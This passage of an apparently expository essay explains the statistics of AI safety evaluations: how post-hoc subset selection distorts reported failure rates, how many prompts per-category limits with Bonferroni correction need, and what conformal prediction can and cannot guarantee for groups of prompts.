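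But the number of failures is the main evidence about the failure rate. A model with a true rate of 38% produces 75 or more failures in over half of its tests, and in those tests the interval usually contains the true rate. Someone who has counted 75 failures doesn't know which of the two models she has tested, so the interval's very poor coverage for the first model is no reason to reject it.

An ancillary statistic avoids this mistake, because its distribution is the same whatever the failure rate. But Debabrata Basu, quoted by Casella, found that it can still lead to a "totally unacceptable" reference set. Suppose a measurement x is equally likely to fall anywhere between the true value θ and θ + 1. The interval from x − 0.95 to x then contains θ 95% of the time. The decimal part of x, such as the .37 in 2.37, is ancillary, because it is equally likely to take any value whatever θ is.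 But for each θ, only one possible measurement ends in .37. Among measurements with that ending, the interval either always contains θ or never does, and the scientist can't tell which.

Sensible subsets can also disagree with each other. As Cousins reports, Buehler had already noticed that overlapping subsets can have biases of opposite sign. Suppose a second invented model fails on 5% of plain English prompts, 35% of disguised English ones, 35% of plain Hindi ones and 65% of disguised Hindi ones. The four kinds are equally common, and the evaluator reports a 95% upper limit from 200 random prompts, using the normal approximation and ignoring the kinds. Her sample happens to include 114 disguised prompts, which is too many, and 86 Hindi prompts, which is too few:

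| Samples with | Coverage of the upper limit |
|---|---|
| 114 disguised prompts | 99% |
| 86 Hindi prompts | 86% |
| 114 disguised prompts and 86 Hindi prompts | 97% |

One reader could call her limit too cautious and another too low, and both would have calculated correctly. Reichenbach's rule favours the 97%, because that figure accounts for both features. Post-stratifying the estimate on both features would be better still. A third feature, such as prompt length, could change the figure again.

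### Searching after the results are in

So far the critic has chosen subsets without looking at which prompts failed. The danger is much greater if she looks first. Return to the test with 20 categories of 50 prompts, and suppose the model's true failure rate is exactly 2% in every category. The average category has one failure. The chance that a particular category has four or more is 1.8%, so the chance that at least one of the 20 does is

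1 − (1 − 0.018)²⁰ ≈ 30%.

Four failures in 50 is an observed rate of 8%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 3.2% to 18.8%. The interval excludes the true 2%, and a report that featured this category would describe a weakness that doesn't exist.

Chance also produces categories that look unusually safe. Each category has a 36% chance of no failures, so about seven of the 20 will have none. A developer who advertised those seven would be describing the same model as the critic who publicised the one with four failures.

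A real search can cover far more than twenty categories. If each prompt has ten yes-or-no labels, an analyst can define a subset by choosing, for each label, whether to require "yes", require "no" or ignore it. Leaving out the full set, that gives 3¹⁰ − 1, or 59,048, subsets. Many contain few prompts or none, and they overlap heavily, so searching them isn't equivalent to running 59,048 independent tests. The search will still almost certainly find some subsets that look alarming and others that look perfect.

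### What makes a subset legitimate

Fisher required that an observer be able to identify the subset before the outcome is known, which rules out the worst cases. This excludes even a list of prompt numbers that an analyst picked from the failures. Anyone can check whether a prompt is on the list, but the analyst could write it only after seeing the outcomes.

Ideally, the evaluator also names the subset before she sees the results. If she chose disguised prompts in advance, the binomial probability of at least four failures in 50 is 1.8%. But if she chose them because they had the most failures out of 20 categories, the relevant figure is the 30% probability that at least one category would have that many.

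Finally, there should be a reason to expect a different failure rate. Imagine that one category in 100 has a true failure rate of 8% and the other 99 have a rate of 2%. Four or more failures in 50 prompts have a probability of about 57% in the first kind of category and 1.8% in the second. Of all the categories that show four or more, only about a quarter are really worse:

(1 × 57%) / (1 × 57% + 99 × 1.8%) ≈ 25%.

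Now suppose earlier evidence gives a 50% probability that disguised prompts have the higher rate. The same four failures raise that probability to 97%, so they are far more convincing when there was already a reason to suspect disguised prompts. A good reason might be an earlier test or a known gap in the model's safety training. An expert's hunch is a weaker reason, since NIST found that question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to models' results.

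Evaluators can still learn from a finished test under these conditions. Anthropic's experts noticed that Claude Opus 5's failures clustered in fiction and role-play by reading transcripts afterwards. A category suspected in this way should be tested again with new prompts. Suppose the evaluator draws 200 and decides in advance that nine or more failures will confirm the weakness. If the true rate is 2%, she has a 2% chance of a false alarm, and if it is 8%, she has a 98% chance of confirming the weakness. She no longer needs to allow for the other 19 categories, because she named this one before the second test.

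A category can also deserve its own interval even when there is no reason to expect a different failure rate. A failure on child safety may do far more harm than a failure on spam, so a regulator may reasonably want separate assurance about it. Fisher's condition does not account for this difference in harm because it concerns only how often failures occur.

### What separate intervals cost

Each extra interval needs its own prompts. To show with 95% confidence that one category's failure rate is below 1%, the evaluator needs 299 random prompts from that category with no failures, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. With one failure, she needs 473 prompts in total, and the result holds only if she planned to run that many from the start.

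Suppose she runs 299 prompts in each of 20 categories. Each limit has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, but she can't claim with 95% confidence that all 20 are right. If the true failure rate were 1% in every category, there would be about a 64% chance that at least one category would produce no failures.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of error by the number of claims. The chance that at least one claim is wrong can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, so allowing 0.25% for each of 20 categories keeps the total at 5% or less. This works even if the categories' results are related. The number of prompts n that she needs in each category then satisfies

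0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05/20, so n = 597.

The table gives the number of prompts needed to support different claims, if none of them produces a failure:

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Prompts in each category | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One category, named in advance, is below 1% | 299 | 299 |
| All 20 categories are below 1% | 597 | 11,940 |
| All 112 combinations of 16 policy areas and seven languages are below 1% | 768 | 86,016 |

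Most of the extra prompts come from having to test every category separately, rather than from the correction. With 20 categories, the correction doubles the number of prompts needed in each, and going from 20 categories to 112 raises that number by less than a third. Requiring zero failures is also very strict. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% everywhere has a 55% chance of getting through 597 prompts without a failure, but almost no chance of doing so in all 20 categories. In practice the evaluator would have to allow a few failures and test even more prompts.

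Only some readers need the corrected limits. A company that planned all along to use the model for medical questions can use the ordinary 95% limit for that category. It needs the correction if it instead chose the category with the best score after seeing the results, and so does a regulator who wants to say that every category is safe. An evaluator with a limited budget will usually do better to test five categories she has good reason to choose than to spread her prompts over 112.

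### How far assumption-free methods can go

Machine learning researchers have studied a closely related problem and found how much of it they can solve without assumptions. Their method, *conformal prediction*, gives a range for a single future outcome, whereas a confidence interval for a failure rate describes an average over many outcomes. The two aren't interchangeable, but both raise the question of which subsets a 95% guarantee can cover.

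Suppose an AI judge scores the harmfulness of a response from 0 to 100, and the evaluator wants to predict the score that a human expert would give. In the common version, *split conformal prediction*, she proceeds as follows:

1. She collects 99 random responses that experts have scored and that nobody used to build the judge.
2. For each one, she calculates the gap between the expert's score and the judge's.
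3. She sorts the gaps and finds the 95th smallest, which might be 12 points.
4. For a new response that the judge scores at 40, she predicts that the expert's score will be between 28 and 52.

If the new response comes from the same population as the other 99, its gap is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest of the original gaps. The proof doesn't require the gaps to follow any particular distribution or the judge to be accurate, although a poor judge produces wide intervals.

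The guarantee is *marginal*, meaning it holds on average over all responses. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) illustrate the weakness with a doctor who predicts a range for how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. Her ranges could be right 95% of the time overall but never right for patients under 25, as long as they are right more than 95% of the time for older patients.

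### Why a guarantee for every case is impossible

Vladimir Vovk, and later Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that when features vary continuously, no useful method can guarantee 95% coverage for every possible combination of features without assumptions. Such a guarantee would make the range as trustworthy for a 24-year-old smoker as for anyone else. But if the outcome can be any number, ranges with this guarantee must have infinite average length.

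However many responses the evaluator has labelled, she can't rule out that the expert scores responses with exactly the new one's features differently from all the others. The expert might always give them 83, for example. To have 95% coverage in that case, the method must include 83 in its range at least 95% of the time. The same argument applies to every other score, so on average the range must cover at least 95 of the 100 points, which makes it useless.

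Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement: at least 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of cases. An easy way to meet it is to use 99.5% ranges for everyone. These miss at most 0.5% of all cases, so even if every miss fell in one group of 10%, that group's coverage would still be 95%. With ordinary 95% ranges, coverage in a group that size could fall to 50% if it contained all the misses.

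The 99.5% ranges may be extremely wide, but the researchers proved that no method can make them meaningfully narrower on average when the features vary continuously. The requirement covers every possible group, including any a critic might assemble from the cases where the method fails.

The obstacle disappears if the groups are simple enough for the amount of data. Barber and colleagues measure the complexity of a collection of groups by its *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases that the groups can separate in every possible way. When this number is small, their method produces ranges close to the best of their type. For groups that a straight cut through the features can separate, the VC dimension is one more than the number of features. With 1,000 labelled cases, a slightly stronger version of the guarantee becomes no better than the trivial solution once there are 2,001 features.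 Programs that process text often represent each prompt with thousands of features, so an evaluator who wants protection for every group of this kind can easily have too many features for the number of labelled cases.

### Groups chosen in advance

If she names a limited number of groups first, she can get exact guarantees. The oldest method, *Mondrian conformal prediction*, sorts the labelled cases into groups that don't overlap and runs the calculation separately in each, so every group has its own 95% guarantee.

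Small groups remain a problem. Aldirawi and Guo (2026) show in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* that, with a 5% error limit, the method needs at least 19 labelled cases in a group. With 18 or fewer, it has to include every possible outcome. They also prove that a broad class of rules has the same minimum when using only that group's cases. Ten overlapping yes-or-no labels can divide the cases into as many as 1,024 separate cells, and 19 cases in all 1,024 would require at least 19,456 labelled responses.

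Newer methods handle overlapping groups without dividing them into cells. As *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) describes, Jung and colleagues estimate an adjustment for each group, then add up the adjustments for all the groups a case belongs to. A disguised Hindi prompt would receive both the adjustment for disguised prompts and the one for Hindi prompts. In *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023) found that the basic form of this approach can fall well short of its intended coverage, even with samples many people would consider large.

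Their own method guarantees exact coverage in every named group if it can add a small random element. Without randomness, coverage is never below the target and exceeds it by at most

(number of groups) / [(number of labelled cases + 1) × (group's share of the population)].

With 20 groups, 10,000 labelled cases and a group that makes up 5% of the population, the formula allows 4 extra points, so coverage is between 95% and 99%. With 1,000 cases it allows 40 points, so coverage could be anywhere from 95% to 100%.

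The guarantee also holds if the mix of groups changes. An evaluator who defines plain and disguised prompts as her groups can keep 95% coverage after attackers switch to disguised prompts, as long as responses within each group stay the same. She loses the guarantee if attackers invent a third approach.

The coverage guarantee from Gibbs and colleagues still averages over repeated draws of the labelled cases as well as the new case, so the ranges from one particular set of labels may have higher or lower coverage. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) bounds the shortfall in coverage for a given set of labels, and with high probability the bound holds for all the named groups at once. In the simplest version, the permitted shortfall is inversely proportional to the group's share of the population, so it is ten times as large for a group with a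 1% share as for one with a 10% share.

### From single outcomes back to failure rates

None of these methods gives a confidence interval for a failure rate. Suppose a model fails on 3% of prompts, and a program predicts "safe" for every response. The program is right 97% of the time, which exceeds a 95% marginal guarantee, but it is wrong about every unsafe response. It would make the same predictions if the failure rate were 0.3%.

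A 95% coverage guarantee for each kind of prompt would expose part of the weakness of a program that always predicts "safe". If the model fails on 10% of disguised prompts, the program is right about only 90% of them. To reach 95%, it would have to answer "safe or unsafe" for some of them, which would warn the user but still not estimate the failure rate. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the guarantees to groups that depend partly on the outcome, so an evaluator could require 95% coverage among the responses that turn out to be unsafe. Nobody can recognise those responses in advance, but the requirement would rule out always predicting "safe".

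Failure rates have a similar limit. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists several proofs that it is impossible, without assumptions, to give useful intervals for the average outcome at each exact set of features, and a failure rate is such an average. If every prompt in a test is different and runs once, the results look the same whether the model has a 50% chance of failing on each prompt or always fails on half of them and never on the rest.

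An evaluator can send a language model the same prompt 299 times in fresh conversations, whereas the doctor can't treat Mr Payne 299 times from the same starting point. If the model never fails, the evaluator has 95% confidence that its failure rate on that prompt, under those settings, is below 1%. Even the narrowest class, a single prompt, can therefore have reliable statistics. She still has to choose a wider group for prompts that users haven't written yet, because she can't repeat those.
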